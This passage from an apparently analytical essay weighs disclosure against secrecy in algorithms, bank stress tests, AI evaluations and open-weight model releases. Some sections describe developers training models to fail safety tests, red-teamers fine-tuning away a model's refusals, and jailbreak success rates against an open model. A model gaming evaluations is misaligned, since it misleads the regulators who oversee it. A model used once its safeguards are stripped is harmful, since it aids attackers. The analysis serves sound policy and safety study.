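- they have the technical capacity to work out how inputs affect decisions
- there is a gap between what the algorithm measures and the outcome it is supposed to achieve

When all three hold, Talbert would disclose the criteria to regulators but not to the people being judged. His examples are credit scoring and internet search. As people came to understand credit scores, an industry grew up to raise them without making anyone more creditworthy. Website owners similarly learned to satisfy search engines' ranking signals without making their pages more informative.

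The condition about a gap between measure and outcome matters most, because it separates the lender that counts credit cards from the one that looks at existing debts. The condition about technical capacity is less convincing. People who can work out a rule will game it whether or not anyone publishes it, so secrecy does less to stop them. The industry that Talbert describes, for example, grew up around secret credit-scoring formulas. Publishing the formulas might have made the gaming worse, but it might also have given ordinary borrowers free access to what others were paying advisers to tell them.

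Talbert's list also leaves out whether people can change the inputs. Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model used age and gender. A claimant who knew exactly how much her age added to her score could have complained, but she could not have changed that amount.

Talbert accepts that withholding criteria has costs. He says people should still be told that an algorithm was involved and what general categories of information it used, and should have a way to challenge the result. He responds to the objection that regulators may fail to act on what they see by proposing to give them stronger auditing powers and better reports. But stronger powers would not help the public notice when an agency had the information and did nothing.

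### Using a system's errors to test the case for secrecy

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), the legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue that people can game algorithms far less often than organisations claim. They say that whether gaming is possible depends on three things: how closely the features an algorithm uses track the quality that should determine the decision, how easily people can change those features, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions. A loan applicant, for example, cannot lengthen her credit history overnight. If she pays her bills on time for several years, she becomes the kind of borrower the lender wants, so approving her loan is not a wrong decision.

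Their definition of gaming is also narrow, covering only behaviour that is bad for society and wins people results they do not deserve. A person who uses a published rule to improve her real eligibility or to escape an unjustified refusal is not gaming. In the loan example, the five new borrowers who opened credit cards and then repaid were not gaming, because they had corrected the lender's mistake.

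Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat organisations that make important decisions about people as agents of the public, to varying degrees. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who is supposed to act for others, as an estate agent acts for a seller, pursues their own interests. An organisation that says disclosure would lead to gaming may sincerely fear it, but may also be hiding a system that is biased, or carelessly or cheaply built. Outsiders cannot tell from the claim alone. Cofone and Strandburg are equally sceptical of trade secrecy claims.

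Their solution is to look first at the system's "error profile", the pattern of its mistakes across types of error and groups of people. Suppose two lenders each have 100 applicants, 50 who would repay and 50 who would not, and each lender misjudges 10.

| | Bad loans approved | Good applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| First lender | 5 of 50 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Second lender | 1 of 50 (2%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |

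Both lenders are 90% accurate, but applicants bear nearly all the harm from the second lender's errors. Under Cofone and Strandburg's test, a lopsided pattern like this, or a large difference in error rates between social groups, creates a presumption in favour of further disclosure. The organisation can rebut the presumption by explaining the pattern. The second lender might show, for instance, that a default costs it many times what it loses by refusing a good customer. If the organisation cannot justify the pattern, a regulator or court can order further disclosure in stages and decide who sees what.

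A practical advantage of this approach is that applicants cannot learn from error rates which feature to change, so a lender can publish the table above without helping anyone game its rule. An earlier draft, *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, gives the example of a regime that publishes error rates but shows code only to regulators. Talbert would have organisations report significant disparities between groups to regulators but not to the public. Cofone and Strandburg have the better argument on this point, because the fear of gaming is no reason to hide the figures.

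Error rates can be hard to obtain, however. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, unless it approves some of them as an experiment. Rotterdam refused to release its outcome records, and Amsterdam's figures looked fair or unfair depending on the measure. Cofone and Strandburg partly avoid this last problem by treating a disparity as a reason to investigate, not as proof of discrimination. Someone must still decide how large a disparity warrants investigation, and an organisation free to choose its own measure will choose a flattering one.

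### The Federal Reserve publishes its stress-test models

Large banks are a harder test of the case for publication than loan applicants are. Banks employ people to study their regulator, while applicants act individually and mostly know little about statistics.

The US Federal Reserve runs an annual stress test on large banks, using its own models to project how much each bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. Since 2020 the result has helped set the bank's capital requirement, which is how much of its funding must come from shareholders, who absorb losses first. For years the Fed published general descriptions of its models but not the full details. In December 2024 it announced that it would revise the test, and banking groups sued that month for more transparency and a greater say. By May 2025 the Fed had agreed in a court filing to disclose the models in full, according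 to *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*.

The Fed released the proposals on 24 October 2025. A staff memo by Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, lists what the Fed would publish for each model, including its equations, variables and coefficients, which set how much each variable counts. The Fed would also invite public comment every year on the recession scenario and any important changes to the models. The board approved the proposals six to one. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) noted that the Fed posted the technical documents online with the proposals, so the public could comment on the disclosure only after it had happened.

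The staff expected that academics and analysts could find faults in the models, banks could plan their capital with fewer surprises, and investors could better judge each bank's risks. Governor Stephen Miran voted in favour, arguing in his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that the test had been obscure from the start and had never faced the scrutiny that public comment would bring.

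The dissenter, Governor Michael Barr, expected banks to game the Fed's models by moving into assets whose risks those models underestimate compared with the banks' own assessments (Barr, 2025, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*). For example, if the published model projects a 4% loss on a type of loan and a bank's analysts expect 8%, the bank can collect the higher interest on a risky loan while holding the capital for a safer one. Barr also expected banks to adjust their balance sheets to look safer for the test, and to take out temporary hedges (trades that offset losses) that they could not realistically maintain in a crisis.

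If many banks did this, they would crowd into the same favoured assets and create a new danger to the whole system. Barr also thought banks would invest less in finding risks for themselves and focus on passing the test. The staff memo conceded part of this, warning of a possible "model monoculture" and of delays in updating the models while risks built up.

Barr's objection to the comment process is harder to answer than his general warning about gaming. Banks will complain about models that overstate their losses and keep quiet about models that understate them, so each round of comments may lower requirements. Academics could object to the models that understate losses, but they have much less at stake and fewer staff.

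He also noted that the Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate the effect on capital. If disclosure did too much harm, the Fed could not "un-disclose" the models. The published details would remain useful until it changed the models substantially.

GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, recalled that as early as 2018 Randal Quarles, a former vice chair of the Fed, had acknowledged "some risk" that banks would exploit extra transparency. Supporters and opponents therefore agreed that transparency would increase the risk of gaming, but disagreed about how much and about what the public would get in return.

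### What followed the Fed's disclosure

The Fed ran the 2026 test before it had finished the reform. According to *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, it kept the banks' existing requirements until 2027, when it could use models that took account of public comments. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' projected capital fell by less in June's test than in any other since the 2020 reform.

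That result is weak evidence of gaming. The banks had little to gain from gaming a test that could not change their requirements. Barr had also pointed out that the proposed 2026 scenario was mild by past standards, and the Fed had proposed changes to the models when it disclosed them. By Barr's account, the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion if the Fed had used them in 2024 or 2025. The Fed's staff expected a change to another model to offset most of this. Even so, the scenario or the models could have produced a better result in 2026 without any bank changing its behaviour.

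Public comments led to two new provisions in the final rules, Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*. The board adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026, again by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, by 鲍, describes the final rules as broadly the same as the proposals. From 2028 the Fed will average each bank's two most recent results. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level. Banks with large trading operations will face two sets of hypothetical market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever produces the larger loss. A bank should therefore find it harder to do well by preparing for only one kind of shock.

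Barr again warned that the changes would significantly weaken the test, while banking groups welcomed them. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, thought the Fed should stop using an "increasingly hollow" exercise to set capital requirements. He suggested using stress tests instead as a flexible way to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. This would also reduce gaming, since banks would have less reason to manipulate a test that didn't set their capital requirements.

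The Fed case therefore describes in detail how expert firms could exploit a published model, but it does not yet show how much they do. Better evidence could come after 2027, if researchers check whether banks have moved towards the assets that the published models treat most favourably.

### Developers who know the exact tests

An AI developer that knows a regulator's exact tests is much like a bank that knows the Fed's equations. It has a strong incentive to pass, expert staff, and the ability to adjust its product before the test. If it trains its model on the test questions, the score will rise faster than the ability or safety the regulator wanted to measure.

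Developers may game a test to get a high score or a low one, depending on what it measures. A developer that wants to show off its model's ability will train for a high score. One that must show its model cannot help someone build a weapon has a reason to want a low score, and could train the model to refuse or fail the test questions. The model would then pass, but it might still answer a user who worded the same request differently.

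None of this requires dishonesty. Engineers tend to fix the failures they can measure, and a known test gives them a list of failures to fix. Barr's worry about banks also applies to AI developers. They might spend less on looking for dangers themselves, and if they all prepared for the same test, their models could share the same blind spots. Published test questions can also end up in a model's training data without the developer choosing to include them.

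If the whole test were secret, developers could not challenge badly designed questions or know what standard they had to meet, and outsiders could not judge whether the regulator was testing for the right things. The same objections apply to any unpublished scheme for reviewing models, including the US government's.

A regulator can avoid much of the conflict by separating the standard from the questions. It can publish the dangers it tests for, the scoring method and the result a model must achieve. A developer can use that information mainly by making its model safer, just as the borrower in the second loan example could pass only by paying off her debts. The questions are more like the credit cards, because a developer could easily satisfy them without making its model any safer, so the regulator should keep them secret and replace them regularly. Once it has retired questions, it can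 publish them with the results so that outsiders can check whether the test was good.

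## Misuse of published weights and technical details

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot undo the release, whereas a regulator can replace a leaked test question and a lender can stop counting credit cards once applicants start opening new ones to qualify. Weights also give a reader more power than any other internals because they are the working model, while a competitor who reads a technical paper would still have to build one.

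### Why a release is permanent

A company that runs a model on its own computers receives every request. It can look for signs of misuse, ban users, fix a safeguard that users have bypassed, or withdraw the model. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. People can run copies on private systems that nobody monitors, and it is often easy for them to train away the model's refusals.

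Limiting who may download the weights does not help much. Meta meant its first LLaMA model only for approved researchers in 2023, but it soon spread to the public (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*). Theft of weights from a developer, or from an examiner with access to them, would cause the same problem.

The features that make misuse hard to stop also make open weights useful. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to the developer. Scientists can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Outsiders can also study the model's internal calculations, as AISI does in some of its safety research. A ban on publishing weights would therefore deprive the public of some transparency as well as some convenience.

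### What a release adds to existing risk

Kapoor and colleagues argued that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what attackers could already do with closed models, web searches and older tools. Information about a pathogen from an open model adds little risk if the same information is already on Wikipedia.

Their test has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the people who might carry it out, establishes how much of this harm already happens, and identifies existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add to the threat, asks how easily society could defend itself against the addition, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could still be right, but none was enough on its own to show that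 open models had increased the danger.

Using this test, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for finding flaws in software. Attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open ones. They judged the risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models let people with no skill produce them in large numbers, and victims had already suffered clear harm. Many of these models could run on a phone, so it was too late to stop them spreading. The best-documented harm from open weights therefore came from small models, although most of the argument has been about the largest ones.

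The February 2024 conclusion about software flaws was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improvements in models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By 2026, both assumptions looked much less likely to hold.

### Weighing defenders' gains against attackers' gains

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their test does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits. A small example with invented numbers shows how to weigh them.

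Suppose 1,000 organisations each have a 2% chance a year of a break-in that costs $1 million. Together they can expect 20 break-ins and $20 million in losses a year. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that is good at finding software flaws, attackers will use the model and each organisation's chance of a break-in will rise to 3%. But any organisation that uses the model to find and fix its own flaws will halve that chance, to 1.5%.

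| What the developer does | Organisations that use the model | Expected break-ins a year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model to itself | none | 20 | $20 million |
| Publishes the weights | 800 | 18 | $18 million |
| Publishes the weights | 400 | 24 | $24 million |
| Gives access only to defenders | 800 | 12 | $12 million |
| Gives access only to defenders | 200 | 18 | $18 million |

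In the second row, the 800 organisations that use the model suffer 12 break-ins a year, at a rate of 1.5%, and the other 200 suffer 6, at 3%. The total of 18 is two fewer than if the model were kept secret. If only 400 organisations used the model, publication would cause four extra break-ins a year. Publication breaks even when two-thirds of organisations use the model.

In the fourth row, the developer gives the model to the same 800 defenders without giving it to attackers. Publishing the weights causes six more break-ins than this, though it is still better than secrecy. But restricted access often reaches fewer people, and if it reaches only 200 organisations, it does no better than publication that reaches 800. People who agree on every number can therefore disagree about a release because they compare it with different alternatives.

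The example leaves out rare disasters. If publication also created a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $5 billion loss, this would cost $5 million a year on average, more than the $2 million saved in the second row. The example also leaves out the benefits to research, privacy and competition, and it assumes that no equally good model is already public. If attackers can already download one, another release gives them almost nothing new, though defenders also gain little from it.

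### OpenAI's worst-case study

Developers used to assess an open release mainly by checking how often the model refused dangerous requests. Attackers can remove those refusals, so refusal rates are a poor measure of what they could do with the weights. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its staff tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

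The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but couldn't build an equally good one from scratch. In this role, they first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general ability barely suffered. They then trained it further in biology and in hacking, and compared it with three other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

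In biology, the retrained model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and below it on the other three. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 model with web access. In hacking, it scored below o3 on every test where either model had any success. Training on 264 practice challenges barely helped. None of the models completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase biological risk but would not significantly advance what the best models could do, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead.

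The design is a large improvement on counting refusals. The team did not retrain the rival open models, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them, a flaw that supports the conclusion. But the training dataset was small, the tools were simple, and most of the biology tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work. A real attacker might therefore have got more out of the model, which weakens the conclusion. OpenAI was also assessing its own product.

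Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one safeguard that might survive a release, but the study's results were not encouraging. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss. Yet with refusals removed, the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. Removing more of the material might work better, but the study did not test this.

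Wallace and colleagues also saw a weakness in judging releases by marginal risk alone. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release would pass, yet after ten of them attackers could have a model that nobody would have agreed to publish at the start. They therefore wanted developers to consider absolute risk too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on release day cannot determine how much harm will follow, since others may retrain the model later. It found that most evaluations still made no systematic comparison with existing models.

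The paper itself might have helped attackers. OpenAI described its methods in general terms and kept the retrained weights, the study's most dangerous product, private. Others could still criticise the study without them.

### How long defenders have to prepare

In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues judged that every model they had evaluated fell well short of the High level in hacking. By April 2026, Anthropic had a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could build complete attacks on software by itself. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. How much this head start helped defenders depended on how soon an open-weight model could build such attacks too.

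AISI measured the gap by giving open and closed models the same tasks and finding which closed model each open one matched. One test had 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level. Another simulated a company network of about 20 computers, where a full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and one released almost seven months earlier on the simulated network. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

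The research group Epoch AI reached a similar figure with its own index of hacking ability. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The gap varies by ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, gives an average lag of four months for general ability in the first part of 2026.

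| Measured by | Open-weight model | Test | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | simulated network attacks | just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | index of hacking ability | 6–7 |

The danger from open-weight models can grow even if they stay equally far behind closed models, because both keep improving. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, released in November, did about as well on three harder simulated networks as a closed Anthropic model from June. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same while the capabilities available to anyone had increased.

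Simulations also differ from real targets. AISI's original networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A single test can make an open model look weak or strong, depending on which model it is compared with. On the 32-step attack, NIST, the US standards agency, found that Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 averaged 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

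The gap matters less if attackers can misuse the closed models anyway. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested this with simulated attackers who used simple techniques. The attackers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The team works for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers and governments distrust open models. The result is more credible because AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two earlier open models. Fasano and colleagues also accepted that defenders could benefit from GLM-5.3.

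Z.ai itself recognised the danger. It delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough to fix some known flaws, but organisations worldwide need much longer to install the patches.

### Signs of harm since GLM-5.3

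Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos had been open-weight from April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He thought that people who warned of disaster had made a testable prediction, and that it was turning out to be wrong.

Many critical flaws in widely used software then emerged in October, along with more reports of hacking. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected an expensive, turbulent period in which the software industry would have to change how it works.

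A rise in known software flaws is poor evidence of misuse, because defenders who search their own software also find more of them. To attribute an attack to open weights, investigators would have to establish which model the attacker used and whether a closed model or an older tool would have worked as well. An attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer. Open weights therefore make misuse harder to measure as well as harder to stop, so a lack of traced attacks is less reassuring than it would be for a closed model.

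### The security case against secrecy

Computer security experts have argued about secrecy for much longer than AI researchers have, and most of them distrust it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces this view to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military codes in 1883. Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should remain secure even if an enemy steals it. In modern encryption, for example, everyone may know the method, and only the key has to stay secret. A stolen key is far easier to replace than the whole system.

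Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a system's design can make an attack harder, but they object to relying on secrecy. Attackers may find a hidden flaw anyway, and secrecy can give the owner false confidence and keep away people who would have reported the flaw. When the US government chooses new encryption standards, it publishes every candidate in full and invites experts to break it. Publishing a design helps only if people study it and someone fixes the flaws they find, a condition that Hall and colleagues credit to the security expert Bruce Schneier.

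Security researchers, however, usually delay publishing some details. Under coordinated disclosure, they first report a flaw privately to the developer, who gets time to repair it before the details become public. This gives the public a record of what went wrong without immediately giving attackers a flaw they can exploit. The practice took decades to become normal, and some companies threatened researchers with legal action during that time. Hall and colleagues see the same hostility in AI, where many companies' terms of service forbid or discourage the testing that would reveal flaws.

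The argument against secrecy is strong when a developer wants to hide how its safeguards work. If a safeguard fails as soon as attackers read a description of it, it was already weak, and independent experts might have found a better one if the developer had disclosed it. Secrecy can still be a sensible extra layer of protection, particularly because nobody yet knows how to make an AI safeguard as dependable as good encryption.

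But Kerckhoffs's principle gives much less support to publishing weights. Kerckhoffs wanted a code that would keep its owner's messages safe even after the enemy had captured the machine. The danger with a model that can attack software is that an enemy will use it, and publishing the weights gives the enemy a copy. A developer could accept the principle completely, publish the design of every safeguard, and still have good reason to keep the weights private.

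### Flaws that can be patched and harms that cannot

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that AI researchers had borrowed too much from the debate over disclosing software flaws. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers because the developer can write a fix and send it to every user. Many harms from AI have no equivalent fix. No software update can stop people from believing a convincing fake of a relative's voice, and a new vaccine takes far longer to produce and distribute than a software fix. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the case for publishing AI research would vary between fields, depending partly on whether an adequate defence was possible and whether attackers would have discovered the same thing anyway.

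Kapoor and colleagues' two cases fit this distinction well. Once a model finds a software flaw, defenders can repair it. They have no similar way to keep a fake sexual image from being humiliating, so they can only try to remove the image and punish the person who made it.

Even for software, a patch protects people only after they install it. Developers of open-source programs such as the Firefox browser often publish the repaired code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the repair to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could build attacks this way by itself. For each Firefox version, they gave it only the information that was public when the version came out, and allowed it up to 48 hours. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October,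 and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The attacks could have stolen files from the computer of anyone who used one of these versions to visit a web page containing the attack.

Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the team spent over $100,000 preparing and refining the Firefox experiments. The team spent about as much on similar attempts against Google's Chrome browser, which failed. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it in the release of 27 October. Lambert noted that an attacker would still have had to set up a malicious page and get people to visit it. Ament and colleagues made no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

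Their experiment does show that a disclosure that was once fairly safe can become dangerous when readers get better tools. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla normally keeps detailed reports of flaws private for several months after the repair, to protect people who are slow to update. This delay helps less when a model can work out the flaw from the repair itself. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security repairs private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster.

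Keeping the code secret permanently would offer less protection than it seems to. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model built complete attacks from 8 of them. It did the same with 8 of 18 Firefox patches. Acting quickly therefore matters more than keeping the code secret, and a short delay before publication is easier to justify than permanent secrecy.

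### What a model reveals about its training data

Published internals can also harm people who never used the system. A model tends to be more confident about examples from its training data than about similar examples that were not in it. Someone who already has a person's record can sometimes use this difference to judge whether the record was in the training data, a technique called membership inference. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a person's record was used also learns that the person has HIV.

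Explanations of a model's decisions can also leak information about its training data. Some systems explain a decision by showing the past cases that influenced it most, and each of those cases may be a real person's record. Others give a number for how much each feature mattered. Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick showed in 2021 that some of these numerical explanations also help an outsider work out who was in the training data. A bank that gives a refused applicant the main reason for its decision reveals far less than one that publishes detailed explanations for thousands of cases.

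Language models can repeat text they memorised in training. In work first released in 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text from OpenAI's GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. They needed only the model's outputs, so keeping weights private does not remove the risk. Publishing the weights makes the risk harder to control, because outsiders can then query the model without limit and see the exact probability it assigns to each word, all without the developer noticing. If the developer later finds that the model has memorised someone's address, it cannot correct the copies that others have downloaded.

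Membership access would tell a woman whether a developer had used her medical records, but an employer or former partner who had a copy of those records could also use it to learn about her. A developer could reduce this danger by asking people to prove their identity and answering only questions about their own data, though it would then have to collect more personal information to run the service.

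Developers can also remove personal details before training, or use training methods that limit how much any one record affects the model, usually with some loss of accuracy. Both approaches leave less personal information in the model to leak, so the developer can disclose more. Some leaks can be prevented simply by checking files before release. Rotterdam could have kept real welfare records out of the charts it sent to journalists this way, without withholding the model.

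## Copying, trade secrets and competition between developers

A competitor that cannot get a model's weights can still save a lot of work by copying from other disclosures. This mainly hurts the company that paid to develop the copied technique, whereas misuse, such as a criminal using a model for hacking, hurts strangers. Customers may get a cheaper product as a result of copying, but the public has reason to care if it discourages investment or makes competition between developers more dangerous.

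### Distillation from displayed reasoning

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of that model's abilities. A developer sends many questions to the stronger model, records the replies, and trains its own model to predict them word by word. The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, which reveals little about how to solve it, but a chain of thought can run to thousands of words, including false starts and checks, so the new model learns much more from each question.

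A developer may need little of this material. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open-weight model from Alibaba on 1,000 questions and the reasoning that one of Google's Gemini models displayed for them. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the number of problems the model solved in a difficult American school mathematics contest from 8 to 15 out of 30. The model was already strong, so the training may mostly have brought out ability it had.

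DeepSeek compared distillation with the main alternative, training a model to reason by trial and error. A mid-sized model trained by trial and error scored 47% on the same contest, while a model of the same size trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's much larger R1 scored 73%. Copying R1's reasoning was also cheaper than trial-and-error training.

In January 2025, days after R1's release, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. DeepSeek later said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages in its training data contained some of their output. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic described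 how it had traced the accounts but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders could not check its conclusions.

Developers have responded by looking for suspicious patterns of use, banning accounts and checking customers' identities. Some, including OpenAI, show users a summary instead of the raw reasoning. Researchers have also proposed subtly altering the displayed reasoning to make it less useful for training other models. These measures don't stop a determined copier. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which produced training data without access to the original chain of thought. Hiding the reasoning makes copying harder, but the answers any public model gives can still be used to train another model.

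### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

A company that explains its model's decisions may also reveal how to rebuild the model. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied explanations based on gradients, which are lists of numbers showing how fast the output changes as each input changes.

The problem is clearest in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. With d inputs, this is

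f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

In a linear model, raising the input x₁ by 1 raises the output by its weight w₁, whatever the other inputs are. The gradient is therefore the list of weights, so a single gradient explanation reveals the whole model. Someone who sees only predictions needs about d queries to work out the weights of a model with d inputs, for instance by changing one input at a time.

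Neural networks take more work to copy. In a small network with one hidden layer, each of h units switches on or off depending on the input. The gradient stays constant until a unit switches, then jumps by an amount that reveals that unit's weights, apart from their sign. Milli and colleagues find each jump by moving along a straight line through the possible inputs and repeatedly halving the stretch that contains it. A few more queries determine the signs. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, the number of queries needed grows only in proportion to h log h, regardless of the number of inputs, d. With predictions alone, it grows at least in proportion to d × h.

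They also tried a more general method on image classifiers, training a copy to match the original's gradients as well as its predictions.

| Model copied | Queries with gradients | Queries with predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-type model, handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
| Small neural network, handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Small neural network, colour photographs | 100 | 10,000 |
| Two larger networks, colour photographs | about a tenth as many as without gradients | – |

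Smoothing the explanations, by averaging gradients over slightly altered versions of the image, gave almost no protection against copying. But gradients gave less of an advantage as the models grew, and the experiments assumed a hypothetical service that returned complete numerical explanations. Companies that sell access to large language models don't normally give users gradients, so the risk applies mainly to simpler systems, such as credit-scoring models.

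Explanations in plain language can leak just as much if they are exact. Many applicants want to know what change would have got them accepted. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations, lists a method that uses such answers to recover a linear model exactly from a few well-chosen queries. Suppose a lender's score is 3 × income − 4 × debts, and an applicant falls 25 points short. The smallest combined change that would get her accepted is 3 more units of income and 4 fewer of debt, since (3 × 3) + (4 × 4) = 25. Telling her this reveals the relative size of both weights and a point at which the decision changes, which is enough to reproduce every decision the rule makes. Telling her only that her debts were too high would reveal far less.

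### What the law protects

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The protection is weaker than a patent's, which gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time in return for publishing the invention. The owner of a trade secret can sue someone who steals it, but not a rival who discovers the same thing independently. The protection ends once the information becomes public.

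A company can show a secret to a regulator without losing legal protection against competitors, as long as the regulator keeps it confidential. Similarly, the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives employees immunity if they reveal a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law, but not if they post the same document online.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide safety data, the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Publishing a company's data could be a taking if the government had promised confidentiality when the company submitted the data, but not if the company knew then that the rules allowed publication. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that allowed the state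 to publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

Secrecy can also harm people outside the industry. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Katyal pointed out that courts often refuse to let criminal defendants see the source code of software that produced the evidence against them. A valid trade secret is a good reason to limit who sees the code, but a poor reason to refuse all access, because a defendant is not a competitor and a court could let her expert examine the code under a confidentiality order.

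### xAI's challenge to California

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the summaries must cover at least 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, how the developer cleaned the data, and whether it bought or licensed the datasets. The law exempts certain security, aviation and defence systems, but has no exemption for trade secrets.

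xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It published a limited summary the next day, which it said revealed no trade secrets, and argued that full compliance would. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company asked the court to suspend the law while the case went on. It made three constitutional claims:

- the law takes its trade secrets without compensation
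- it forces the company to speak, in violation of the First Amendment
- it is too vague about which datasets it covers and how much detail developers must give

xAI cited both the Monsanto and the Massachusetts decisions. It argued that developers gain an advantage by finding good data that their rivals are not using, and that the law would give those rivals a "roadmap". Consumers, it said, care far more about how well a model performs.

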